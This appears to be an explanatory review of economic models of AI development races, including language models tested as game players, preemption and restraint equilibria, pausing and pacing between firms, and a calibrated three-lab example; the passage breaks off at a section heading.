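*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reports results from the same game with seven language models as players. Over the first five rounds, people made unsafe moves 56% of the time. The figure was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

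Some models responded to the stated risk much more strongly than people did. Gemini 3 Flash always made the unsafe choice when the maximum risk was 10%, but did so 72% of the time when it was 60% and 54% of the time when it was 90%. Claude Opus 5 was almost always unsafe at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. But GPT-5-nano made the unsafe choice between 12% and 15% of the time at all three levels.

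Each model's play also varied less than people's. Pham and colleagues clustered the first five rounds of each player's race into eleven common patterns. People's races included all eleven, but every race by Claude Opus 5 and 93% of those by Claude Sonnet 5 fell into just two, both of which begin with a safe move by each player. The comparison favours people, because it sets hundreds of individuals against repeated runs of one model playing a copy of itself. Even so, a simulation that filled an AI race with copies of one model would miss much of the variety in human play.

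Models with similar rates of unsafe play could also be responding to different information. Pham and colleagues measured how much each piece of information helped predict a player's next move. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5. The gap between the players mattered most for GPT-5-nano, and the maximum risk mattered most for two of the Gemini models.

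It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues report a detailed comprehension test for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the group of seven. The model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time. Its moves also depended on irrelevant details. Changing the story around the game changed how the model played when the letter P stood for a safe move, but not when Q did.

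Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players. When the prompt didn't describe its character, GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead, which fits the idea that players who are behind take more risks. When the prompt described it as a keen risk-taker, the pattern reversed, with unsafe moves 50% of the time when it was last and 63% when it was leading. This may only be because frequent unsafe moves had put it in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano's play varied little with its position.

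The prompt affected the models' play more than their position in the race did. In the models tested with six prompts, each describing a different attitude to risk, switching from the most cautious prompt to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's measured attitudes to risk barely correlated with their play. If a company used AI agents to make such choices, its instructions could therefore matter more than whether the agents were ahead or behind.

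## A shared catastrophe: whether greater danger slows the race

Developers may not slow down even if their technology could destroy everyone, themselves included. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues pointed out that a firm that leaves the race still suffers if a rival causes the disaster. David Tan, a finance researcher, goes further, arguing that the size of the disaster has no effect on when a racer deploys. In three other models, a larger disaster can hold racers back. These models differ from Tan's mainly in what a player can prevent by waiting.

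### Tan's preemption game

Tan (2025) begins *The Suicide Region* with the puzzle of why the United States and China are speeding up their investment in AI while acknowledging that AGI could cause a global catastrophe. Finance theory advises investors to delay an irreversible decision while its results are very uncertain, and in some models even rivals for a single prize hold back.

Two states in Tan's game each have the option to deploy AGI. The race has no fixed distance, and either state can end it at any time by deploying. The prize has a value V that changes at random:

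dV = µV dt + σV dZ

Here µ is the average growth rate, σ is the volatility and dZ is a small random shock. Safety improves with research time. After τ years, AGI is safe with probability

π = 1 − e^(−λτ)

where λ is the speed of learning. If λ is 0.1, the probability is 39% after five years and 80% after 16.

Deployment costs I, and a catastrophe costs each state D. Tan allows the loser a share S of the prize but expects it to be close to zero. When S is zero, the state that deploys (the leader) and the one that doesn't (the follower) can expect

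leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

A state is indifferent between the two roles when these payoffs are equal. The term (1 − π)D appears in both, so it cancels, which leaves

V = I/π

Tan calls this value the preemption threshold. (With a loser's share of S, it is I/((1 − 2S)π).) Above it, each state would rather deploy than let its rival deploy. But the leader breaks even only when V reaches

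(I + (1 − π)D)/π

Between these two values lies what Tan calls the "suicide region", where states deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

Suppose deployment costs 10, AGI is 80% likely to be safe, and the prize is worth 40. The table shows what happens as the catastrophe becomes more severe.

| Cost of catastrophe to each state | Preemption threshold | Break-even value | Payoff from deploying | Payoff if the rival deploys |
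|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.5 | 25 | 12 | −10 |
| 200 | 12.5 | 62.5 | −18 | −40 |
| 400 | 12.5 | 112.5 | −58 | −80 |

A state is always 22 better off deploying first than letting its rival do so. Each extra unit of D raises the break-even value by (1 − π)/π, or 0.25 here, but doesn't change the preemption threshold, so the loss-making range widens as the catastrophe gets worse. In a May 2026 revision, Tan adds a planner who counts both states' losses. With D at 200, this planner would wait until the prize reached 112.5.

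The probability of catastrophe, unlike its size, affects the preemption threshold. If AGI were only 40% likely to be safe, the threshold would double to 25, because a deploying state would be less likely to get the prize. But this restrains states only weakly. Suppose the prize stays at 40, D is 200 and λ is 0.1. Less than three years into the research, π passes 25% and each state wants to deploy before the other, even though the chance of catastrophe is still 75%. A state without a rival wouldn't break even by deploying until π reached 87.5%, after about 21 years.

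Even the break-even value understates how long a lone state would wait, because it leaves out µ and σ, and uncertainty is the usual reason for delay. If the prize grows by 2% a year with a volatility of 40%, the discount rate is 5% and π stays at 0.8, then under the standard option formula the state waits until V is five times the break-even value, or 312.5 when D is 200. It gains from waiting because it can still decide not to deploy if the prize shrinks.

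Tan contrasts this race with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a nuclear first strike preserves the peace, so its payoff from waiting doesn't include D. The threshold for striking then has the same formula as the break-even value above, and it rises with the destructiveness of war. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* presents the argument to policy readers and adds that states regard defeat and the loss of sovereignty as worse than a high risk of catastrophe. The cancellation doesn't need that premise, because in Tan's formulas a state whose rival deploys safe AGI only misses the prize.

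The behaviour of the United States and China is only weak evidence that the harm from a shared catastrophe cancels out, because governments that thought a catastrophe unlikely would speed up even if the harm did not cancel.

### When the catastrophe term doesn't cancel

The catastrophe term cancels because the follower faces the same risk as the leader. Suppose instead that a state's own AGI would be safe with probability π₁ and its rival's with probability π₂. The state then prefers to deploy first when V is above

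(I + (π₂ − π₁)D)/π₁

With π₁ at 0.8 and D at 200, a rival whose AGI is 90% safe raises the threshold from 12.5 to 37.5. Doubling D raises it to 62.5. A state with a safer rival therefore becomes more cautious as the catastrophe grows.

A more dangerous rival has the opposite effect. If the rival's AGI is only 75% safe, the threshold falls to zero, and the state would deploy even for no prize to prevent the rival from deploying. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium" and suggests it helps explain why Elon Musk founded xAI, which Musk presented as a corrective to OpenAI and Google.

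The saviour premium speeds up both states only if they disagree about who is safer, each believing that it is. If they agreed that one was 80% safe and the other 75%, the less safe state would have a threshold of 26.7, and a larger catastrophe would raise that threshold.

The same formula applies when waiting gives a rival time to improve. Suppose a state that holds back today expects its rival to deploy later, when the rival's AGI will be 90% safe instead of 80%. Ignoring any discount for the delay, the state's threshold is again 37.5 and rises with D. Safety also improves over time in Tan's game, but Tan compares leading and following at the same moment, so a state that lets its rival go first gains no research time.

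Both states could also hold back for good. With a prize of 40 and D at 200, a state loses 18 by deploying and nothing if neither ever deploys. Mutual waiting breaks down in Tan's game because the prize can grow without limit. Once the prize passes 62.5, a state would gain by deploying even if its rival never did. Each state would then want to deploy just before the other, and the same reasoning applies at slightly lower prizes, all the way down to 12.5.

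A limit on the prize would change this. Suppose V could never exceed 80 and safety stayed at 80%. With D at 200, waiting would still break down, because V could exceed the break-even value of 62.5. With D at 400, the break-even value is 112.5, so a state that trusted its rival to wait would never have a reason to deploy. Racing would still be an equilibrium, but the larger catastrophe would make mutual restraint one too.

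Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a serious AI accident short of global ruin, wouldn't slow the race by itself, because it would only raise the states' estimates of D. If each state believes it is safer than the other, the accident would speed up the race. But an accident could also convince each state that the other was now willing to wait, or lower their estimates of π, which would raise the preemption threshold.

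### Restraint as a second equilibrium

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, include mutual restraint in their model from the start. Two countries choose simultaneously between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI, and the winner gets A while the loser gets B. If both choose the same pace, they have equal chances of winning. If only one accelerates, the other wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both suffer an expected loss of c.

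With A at 100, B at 20 and x at 0.2, a country's expected payoffs are as follows.

| | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the baseline | 60 | 36 − c |
| Accelerate | 84 − c | 60 − c |

Tan's cancellation appears in the right-hand column. Once the rival accelerates, a country pays c whatever it does, so accelerating is always 24 better. In the left-hand column, only the country that accelerates brings about the cost, and it does better to hold back if c is above 24. In general, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

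(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c

The danger has to exceed only what a country can expect to gain by accelerating alone. That gain is never more than half the difference between winning and losing, and the difference here is 80.

When c is below 24, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. The LessWrong essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the popular view that the AI race is one. When c is above 24, the countries are in a coordination game, in which each wants to match the other. At c = 40, for example, each gets 60 if both hold back and 20 if both accelerate. A country that holds back alone gets −4, so each needs good evidence that the other is holding back. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress ways for the countries to verify each other's pace.

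Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however large c becomes, because the model assumes that one accelerating country creates as much danger as two. Abraham and colleagues mention changing this assumption as a possible extension. If the cost were 40 when one country accelerates and 70 when both do, a country facing an accelerating rival would get −4 by holding back and −10 by accelerating. Holding back would then be better whatever the rival did, and the race would stop.

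The RAND report also models a longer race, in which AGI fails to arrive in each round with probability p. The countries can choose again every round, so they can agree to hold back and threaten to accelerate permanently if either breaks the agreement. If the pace of development doesn't affect what they earn along the way, the agreement holds when

c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B)

With p at 0.9, c has to exceed only 2.4 instead of 24 for restraint to hold. A country that breaks the agreement has a 10% chance of benefiting before its rival responds, and afterwards both countries are on course to suffer c. Restraint is easier still if careful development is more profitable in the meantime. But the threat of a response works only if countries can detect acceleration quickly, and it weakens if AGI could arrive at any moment, because p is then lower. With p at 0.2, c would have to exceed 19.2.

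In this model, acceleration affects who wins but not how soon AGI arrives. Another RAND publication, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), adds risks that accumulate during the race and finds that they could also create conditions for cooperation.

### A moratorium out of self-interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a state would pause work on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, for its own benefit. Each of two states either pauses, which makes its AI completely safe, or races, which leaves a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. If both make the same choice, the state that is ahead wins with probability

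P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is the gap in capability and σ is uncertainty. A state that races while its rival pauses gains 0.15 in relative capability, the same amount as the safety it gives up. With σ at 0.1, a racing state that starts level therefore wins 82% of the time instead of 50%.

A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs both states C, which can be greater than 1. Write s for the safety of a racing state, 0.85 here, and q for a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. If its rival pauses, the state also prefers to pause when

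C ≥ (W/(1 − s))(1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ))q − 1

If its rival races, it still prefers to pause when

C ≥ (sW/(1 − s))(e^((1 − s)/σ) − 1)q − 1

These formulas give the following thresholds for C.

| Winner's advantage W | Gap Δ | Uncertainty σ | A mutual pause is stable above | A mutual pause is the only stable outcome above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
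| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.79 | 4.31 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3.56 | 3.56 |

A pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller, because a state gains less by racing. More uncertainty also helps. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but one of the states always wins in their formula, so σ in effect measures how much luck affects who wins. It is the inverse of decisiveness in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

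A gap between the states has mixed effects. When Δ is 0.2, racing alone instead of pausing with the leader raises the laggard's chance of winning by 26 points, from 12% to 38%, but creates a 5.7% risk of catastrophe. A level state that races alone gains 32 points but creates a 12.3% risk. A catastrophe must therefore be more severe to make pausing attractive to a laggard than to a level state. If C is between 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Above 3.56 both pause, and coordination is no longer a problem because the leader would pause whatever the laggard did.

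A severe enough catastrophe can also make a state pause alone, which never happens in the RAND report's one-round game. When σ is 0.1 and two evenly matched states both race, the risk of catastrophe is 15%. If one pauses, it still wins 18% of the time, and its AI is then safe, so the total risk falls to 12.3%. When C is above 8.86, that reduction is worth the pausing state's lower chance of winning.

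Unusually, the "pause" in this model always ends with one of the states building safe superintelligence. If a moratorium left both states with nothing, and this was no better than losing a winner-take-all race, level states would keep to it only if C exceeded 5.67, instead of 1.59. The result also depends on the 15% risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. They note that median estimates for human extinction are closer to 5%. At 5%, with a correspondingly smaller gain in speed, a stable mutual pause would require C to exceed 2.93.

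Roussel and colleagues argue that states' estimates of C are rising. They cite a poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, the creation of government AI safety institutes, and a 2023 open letter, signed by more than 30,000 people, that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. These developments show greater concern about AI, but they don't show how governments weigh a catastrophe against losing the race. The Trump administration's 2025 plan for winning the race suggests that it still places a high value on victory.

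### When waiting makes the technology safe

In the model by Stafford and colleagues, states choose between waiting, deploying their most powerful version of the technology and deploying a weaker one. Research during a delay can raise a state's knowledge, which has three levels, and a state at the top level can deploy without any risk. A win is worth 0, a loss −e (where e is enmity) and a disaster −1.

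Suppose both states are at the middle level and wait until one of them reaches the top. Each is equally likely to get there first, so each expects −e/2. If one instead deploys the weaker version, it causes a disaster with probability d and fails harmlessly with probability f. It then expects −d − fe/2, so it prefers to wait when

d ≥ (1 − f)e/2

In one of their examples, e is 0.3, f is 0.5 and d is 5%. Waiting would require a risk of at least 7.5%, so the states deploy the weaker version. The model measures losses relative to a disaster, so making the disaster twice as bad halves e to 0.15 and lowers the required risk to 3.75%. The worse disaster slows the race here by letting both states wait for the safe technology, provided that the powerful version carries a risk of at least 7.1%.

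A higher probability of disaster can also make states more careful. Stafford and colleagues give one state a head start, set enmity at 0.3, and vary the risk from deploying the most powerful version. Below about 17%, both states always deploy that version. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard waits and the leader deploys the weaker version, although both would deploy the powerful one if the laggard caught up. Above 20%, both wait while one is ahead, and they deploy only the weaker version if they draw level.

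The total risk of disaster drops at 17% and again at 20%. Between those points it rises, because the states behave the same way while each use of the powerful version becomes more dangerous. With enmity at 0.6, the leader never stops deploying the weaker version.

These results describe the safest equilibrium in each case, so they assume that the states coordinate on it. They depend less on the most advanced technology being completely safe, since Stafford and colleagues obtain largely similar results when it carries some risk.

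### The assumption behind each conclusion

Tan's conclusion depends on the rival deploying at the same time and with the same risk whether or not a state holds back. For Abraham and colleagues, the danger exists only if someone accelerates, and restraint is stable only while each country believes the other won't accelerate. The moratorium Roussel and colleagues describe requires a pause that makes superintelligence safe without preventing its development. In Stafford and colleagues' model, states hold back because they expect research to reduce the danger before a rival decides to take the risk.

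## Races with a danger threshold but no finish line

AI companies sell what they have built while they work on the next version, so the company with the better model earns more even if nobody wins outright. A company that falls behind can catch up later, but it earns less until it does. The lost income can be enough to make rivals develop a technology past the point where both would prefer to stop.

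### Competing for position

Rasmusen's draft on rivalry, once titled "Races for Relative Position, Ending and Endless", covers contests with and without a last period. Two players choose their effort in each period, and effort raises a player's chance of moving from behind to level or from level to ahead. Players may receive a payoff each period based on their position, a final payoff at the end, or both. Rasmusen treats an arms race as a contest whose last period is so distant that the final payoff hardly matters.

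Players try hardest when they are level, because each could then either take the lead or fall behind. Suppose payoffs depend only on the final position, with 100 for being ahead, 50 for being level and nothing for being behind. If one player spends *a* and the other spends *b*, the first gains a step with probability 0.3 + 0.04(√*a* − √*b*). In the last period, each player spends 4 if they are level and 1 if either is a step ahead.

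In the period before that, level players spend 1.96 each, a leader spends 0.58 and a follower 0.41. The leader spends more than the follower because if the follower draws level, both will spend heavily in the last period. Being ahead rather than level is worth 38 at that point, while being level rather than behind is worth 32.

Rasmusen extends this ranking to longer contests but marks a crucial step of the proof as flawed, so the ranking is established only for the last two periods. Hörner (2004), in *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead*, found that competition in an endless race is generally not fiercest when the firms are closest. Firms invest when they are far enough ahead to secure a lasting lead, and when they are behind and want to stop the leader from pulling further ahead.

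An endless contest also allows outcomes that a last period would prevent. Two players could both keep their effort low if each expected the other to answer any breach with a long spell of very high effort. Rasmusen found the endless version less interesting because it has so many equilibria. With a dangerous technology, this multiplicity matters a great deal because rivals might restrain each other without a treaty or a regulator.

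### Stopping for good

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, said they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too. Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin*, first released in July 2026, with these remarks and ask why such a pause is difficult.

In the model, two firms develop at full speed until they stop, and stopping is final. A disaster would end both firms' profits forever. Its hazard rate depends on the frontier, the more advanced firm's technology, as if the disaster lay at an unknown level of technology and struck when the frontier crossed it. Once both firms have stopped, the danger ends and they keep their profits.

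Consider a firm whose rival has already stopped. If it continues a little longer, it raises all its future profits by some percentage but may lose them all. It should stop when

proportional gain in profit per year ≤ hazard rate

If another month of work would add 1% to all future profits and carry a 2% risk of disaster, the firm should stop. The discount rate doesn't affect this choice, because the firm keeps earning while it develops. Tan's cancellation doesn't occur, because the last active firm ends the danger by stopping.

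Fudenberg and Koh prove that this rule gives an upper limit on how far the frontier can go, as long as firms see each other stop immediately. The limit is the point at which one of two level firms would stop if the other stayed where it was. If one firm has stopped by then, the other has no reason to continue. A firm still racing at the limit therefore knows that its rival will stop as soon as it does, so it stops. The argument also works for more than two firms.

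The frontier always advances at least to the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never left the start. This lower limit follows from Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that a more advanced rival never reduces the proportional gain from progress. The last firm to stop therefore has at least as much reason to continue as a firm whose rival never left the start.

In one example, firms compete for shares of a market. When a firm is level with its rival, its profits grow at a rate of 0.3 per unit of progress because its product is worth more, and at a further 0.5 because it takes customers from the rival. The hazard rate starts at 0.2 and rises by about half with each unit. The ceiling is at 3.5 units, where the hazard rate reaches 0.8, and the floor is at 1.9 units.

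Two firms that could commit to stopping together would stop after 1.0 unit, when the hazard rate reaches 0.3. Neither gains customers when both advance at the same pace, so the 0.5 doesn't affect their decision. But in the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh compute, both advance to the ceiling. In this example, competition for customers raises the chance that the disaster has happened by the time they stop from 22% to 78%, even though there is no final prize.

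When market share depends more steeply on relative technology, both firms may stop short of the ceiling, one earlier than the other. In their August 2026 revision, Fudenberg and Koh show that every equilibrium reaches the ceiling if and only if a firm gains more when both stop there than when it stops first at any earlier point.

A higher hazard lowers both limits, but only because stopping removes the danger. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a technology that remains dangerous after development ends. A firm then faces the existing risk whatever it does, and only the added risk from further progress counts against continuing. If λ is the hazard rate, λ′ the rate at which it rises with progress and r the discount rate, the firm stops when its proportional gain is at most

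λ′ / (r + λ)

Suppose r is 0.1, λ is 0.2 and λ′ is 0.08. The limit is 0.27, so a firm that gains 0.2 from further progress stops. If λ were 0.4 with the same λ′, the limit would be 0.16 and the firm would continue, because its future would already be so uncertain that it had little left to protect. A severe but steady danger therefore cannot stop this kind of race.

### Late news and distrust

In practice, a firm may not know for some time that its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh study the effect of this delay in a simpler case, where a firm with technology x and a rival with technology y earns profits in proportion to

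e^(αx − βy)

Here α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which the rival's progress lowers them. If α is 0.10, β is 0.04, and one unit of progress takes a year at full speed, a firm's profits grow by about 6% a year when both firms race.

If the hazard is constant and above 10% a year, both firms stop immediately, provided each can see the other stop. If the hazard is between 6% and 10%, both would be better off stopping together. But a firm whose rival had stopped would carry on, because it would gain 10% a year by doing so. The race therefore continues until the disaster happens.

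Now let the hazard be 12% and the discount rate 10%, and measure payoffs in years of current profit. Each firm gets 10 if both stop now and 6.25 if both race forever. A firm that stops first falls behind and remains in danger until its rival finds out, so whether it gains depends on the length of the delay. It does better than in an endless race only if the average delay is shorter than

(λ − α + β) / (rα)

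which is six years here. If news takes longer than that, racing forever is an equilibrium and the disaster is certain. A hazard of 20% would extend the limit to 14 years, because racing would be even less attractive.

When news travels faster, each firm wants to be the second to stop. But if the average delay is one month, stopping second instead of first is worth only about 0.11 years of profit, while each extra month of joint racing costs each firm about 0.05 years, so neither has much reason to hold out. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, under certain conditions, when detection is fast enough, firms overshoot the ceiling by an average distance that is at most roughly proportional to the delay.

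Distrust is harder to overcome. Suppose each firm thinks there is a 25% chance that its rival is irrational and will never stop. Rational firms could agree on a date to stop, but each might secretly continue until it had proof that the other had stopped. Or one firm could stop first and hope that its rival would follow. The table gives a firm's expected payoff from each course, using the same numbers as before.

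| Average delay | Stop on the agreed date | Wait for proof | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 8.46 | 8.38 | 5.13 | 6.25 |
| 5 years | 8.46 | 8.59 | 5.85 | 6.25 |
| 1 year | 8.46 | 8.93 | 7.51 | 6.25 |

With a ten-year delay, an agreement to stop on a set date holds, because waiting for proof would mean too many more years of danger. Racing forever is also an equilibrium, since neither firm would stop first. With a five-year delay, the agreement fails because waiting for proof becomes the better choice. Neither firm gains by stopping first, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. With a one-year delay, a firm can gain by stopping first, and the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most 10%.

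As detection improves, matters can therefore get worse and then better. Detection first removes the reason to honour an agreement on trust, and only later becomes good enough to reward a firm for going first.

### Pausing while safety catches up

If a firm could resume development after stopping, its rival would have more reason to stop too. In September 2026, Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing capability work so that safety research and institutions can catch up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when profit-seeking firms would do this without government intervention.

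Each of the two firms can develop at any speed from zero to one, where one is full speed, and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a constant speed g between zero and one. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard that may increase with the distance. If the firms pause, the hazard continues until the threshold catches up with what they have already built.

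Profits depend on α and β as before. Racing means developing at full speed whatever happens. Under the pacing strategy, two firms that are level with each other race up to the threshold and then advance with it at speed g. If they are slightly above it, they pause. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader decides whether to wait.

Because the hazard may change with distance, Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in a single number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard under which racing from the threshold would be worth the same as it is under the actual hazard. If the actual hazard is constant above the threshold, the two are equal.

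The first cutoff comes from comparing joint racing with joint pacing. When both firms race, each makes 1 − g more progress a year than when both pace, so their profits grow faster by

(1 − g)(α − β)

If the effective hazard is below this level, both firms prefer racing. Either firm can also secure the racing payoff by racing, whatever its rival does, because the rival can never get further than it would in a joint race. A promise to pace would therefore not last.

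The second cutoff applies to a leader whose rival will race regardless. If the leader slows to speed g, it gives up 1 − g units of its own progress a year, while its rival's progress stays the same. Racing remains its best reply unless the effective hazard exceeds

(1 − g)α

The cutoffs are 3% and 5% when α is 0.10, β is 0.04 and g is 0.5. The next table shows what firms that are level with each other at the threshold can expect, again in years of current profit and with a discount rate of 10%.

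| Constant hazard above the threshold | Both pace | Both race | Which strategies are equilibria? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14.3 | 16.7 | Racing |
| 4% | 14.3 | 12.5 | Racing and pacing |
| 6% | 14.3 | 10.0 | Pacing |

At exactly 3% and exactly 5%, both racing and pacing are equilibria. These results are for strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions and the threshold. Below 3%, no such equilibrium has level firms at the threshold pacing forever. If firms can also respond to the whole history of the race, Fudenberg and Koh prove that joint racing is the only outcome at low hazards when

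r + effective hazard > (α² + β²)/(α − β)

The right side is 19.3% here. With a 2% hazard, their proof rules out more elaborate forms of cooperation only if the discount rate exceeds 17.3%, so it does not rule them out at the 10% used in the table.

At a 4% hazard, both firms would prefer that both pace, but neither can bring that about alone. Suppose a leader at the threshold is one year of progress ahead of a rival that will always race. The leader expects 12.5 if it races too, and 12.3 if it paces until the rival catches up and then races. As in the RAND model of mutual restraint, each firm has to believe that the other will cooperate.

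Above 5%, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never will, so racing everywhere is no longer an equilibrium. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention biological weapons as a possible real example of such self-interested caution. These weapons are fairly likely to infect whoever uses them, which may help explain why countries have rarely used them even though the treaty against them is weak. The example is only suggestive, since countries may have had other reasons not to use them.

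Restraint is possible at lower levels of danger when firms can resume racing, because a firm that breaks the arrangement gains less if its rival can start racing again. When stopping was final, firms had a joint interest in stopping at any hazard above 6%, but did so only above 10%. In the newer model, restraint becomes possible as soon as it benefits both firms. If g were close to zero, pacing would be almost the same as stopping, and it would be an equilibrium from a hazard of about 6%.

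A leader that has reached the danger threshold may wait for its rival if it expects the rival to cooperate after catching up. At a 4% hazard, it waits if its lead is no more than about 4.6 years of full-speed progress, and prefers to race on if its lead is longer. Above a 5% hazard, it waits however far ahead it is. A leader that waits loses only the extra profit from being ahead, whereas a leader close to the finish in a winner-take-all race would risk the whole prize.

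The firms must start cooperating before they are too far above the threshold, because the danger continues during a pause until safety catches up. At a 4% hazard, two equally advanced firms would pause only if they were within about 1.0 year of full-speed progress above the threshold. A pause from that limit would last about two years. If they were further above the threshold, both would prefer to race forever. At a 6% hazard, they would pause from as far as 2.4 years of progress above it. An agreement that could work early on would therefore fail if it were made a few years later.

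Faster safety progress also favours pacing. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 1.2% and 2%, since a firm would give up less by staying at the threshold. But if the hazard starts at zero and grows gradually with distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even when g is very close to one, because a racing firm then moves away from safety so slowly that the hazard stays low for a long time.

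In both models, firms lose only their own future profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that also cared about other people's losses would find it easier to pace. The cutoffs therefore show when self-interest alone is enough to make firms pace, and a society that counted everyone's losses would want restraint at much lower hazards.

### Watching what rivals do

AI companies often use a model internally before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh model this by adding a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. A capability becomes visible to the rival, earns profits and creates danger only once it is deployed. A firm that breaks away from pacing can therefore build a lead before its rival notices. With a one-year lag and g = 0.5, that lead would be half a year of full-speed progress.

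Whether pacing survives depends on the hazard and on the lag before a rival responds. Below a 3% hazard, pacing fails however short the lag. Above 5%, pacing is an equilibrium whatever the lag, because racing is unattractive even against a rival that responds late. Between the two cutoffs, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers above, the longest workable lag is 9.3 years at a 4% hazard, 1.5 years at 3.2% and about four months at 3.05%. Transparency makes the most difference when pacing is only slightly better than racing.

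Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. Their example is an embedded evaluator, such as the advanced-AI testing organisation METR, that could follow a company's internal research and shorten the lag.

This seems to conflict with the precipice model, in which publishing every team's capability can raise the risk of disaster. But teams in that model choose their safety level only once, so they can't respond if a rival cuts precautions. Fudenberg and Koh note that such a static model leaves out questions of observing rivals and coordinating over time.

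In their own models, a firm can see whether its rival has slowed down or sped up and do the same. This information helps because the firm can still respond to its rival's choice. A small lead is also worth less, since it brings somewhat higher profits rather than the whole prize.

Seeing a rival's actions can help even in a race with a finish line. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, for example, a firm can gain by committing to a slower pace. But the threat of a later response weakens near the finish, so openness about each developer's pace is most useful when much of the race remains.

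Rivals can also learn from disclosure how promising a project is. Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2025), in *Information disclosure in preemption races*, study firms that receive separate hints about the value of the same risky project and compete to invest first. When the firms are alike and the first to invest takes everything, competition eliminates all the gains, and how much the firms disclose does not affect total welfare. When one firm's information is more public than another's, requiring all firms to disclose more can reduce welfare.

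A single report from an AI company can contain all of these kinds of information. A test result may show that the company has stopped scaling up, that it is only slightly ahead, or that a new method works. Regular reports on the pace of internal development would best support pacing, since rivals could keep adjusting to them. A one-time announcement of who is ahead, made just before developers commit to their final training runs, would more closely resemble the precipice model.

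## What would slow the race: a calibrated example and four remedies

Fudenberg and Koh's models show when rivals have reason to hold back, but not how much restraint would slow a race or reduce its danger. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates both for a hypothetical race between three AI laboratories. Gan assumes that the laboratories finish in 18 months with a 75% risk of catastrophe. In the model, a common limit on research speed lengthens the race to 69 months and lowers the risk to about 6%.

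### How delay changes the danger

Capability in this race runs from 0, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan takes both milestones as given. Each laboratory has computing power that doubles every six months, and it divides this compute between serving customers, capability research and safety research. If K is its total compute, x the share that goes to capability research and F its capability, then F grows at the rate

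φ(F) √(xK)

The speed of progress grows with the square root of research compute, so four times as much compute only doubles the speed. The factor φ(F) represents how much AI helps AI research, and it grows tenfold over the race. A laboratory that puts half its compute into capability research needs about 15 months for the first half of the scale and three months for the second.

Each laboratory also spends 5% of its compute on safety research, which adds steadily to a stock of safety knowledge, S. The hazard rate of a catastrophe is

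[h(F) + k(F)F′] e^(−S)

where F′ is the speed of progress. The term h(F) is the state hazard, the danger of having a model of that capability in use, which builds up for as long as a laboratory stays at that level. The term k(F)F′ is the step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, which builds up with each gain in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both. A year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level by 64%.

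A laboratory that slows down reaches each level with more knowledge, but it also spends longer there. Gan calls the net effect the "value of a month", the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the total hazard over the whole race. At full speed, the extra knowledge from another month would reduce this total by about 0.11 and the longer exposure would add back almost 0.03, which makes the value of a month 0.083, or 8.3%. This would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. In Gan's main example, each further month is worth less as the laboratories slow down. If the laboratories learned nothing from safety research, delay would only lengthen their exposure to the hazard.

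### Why the laboratories don't wait

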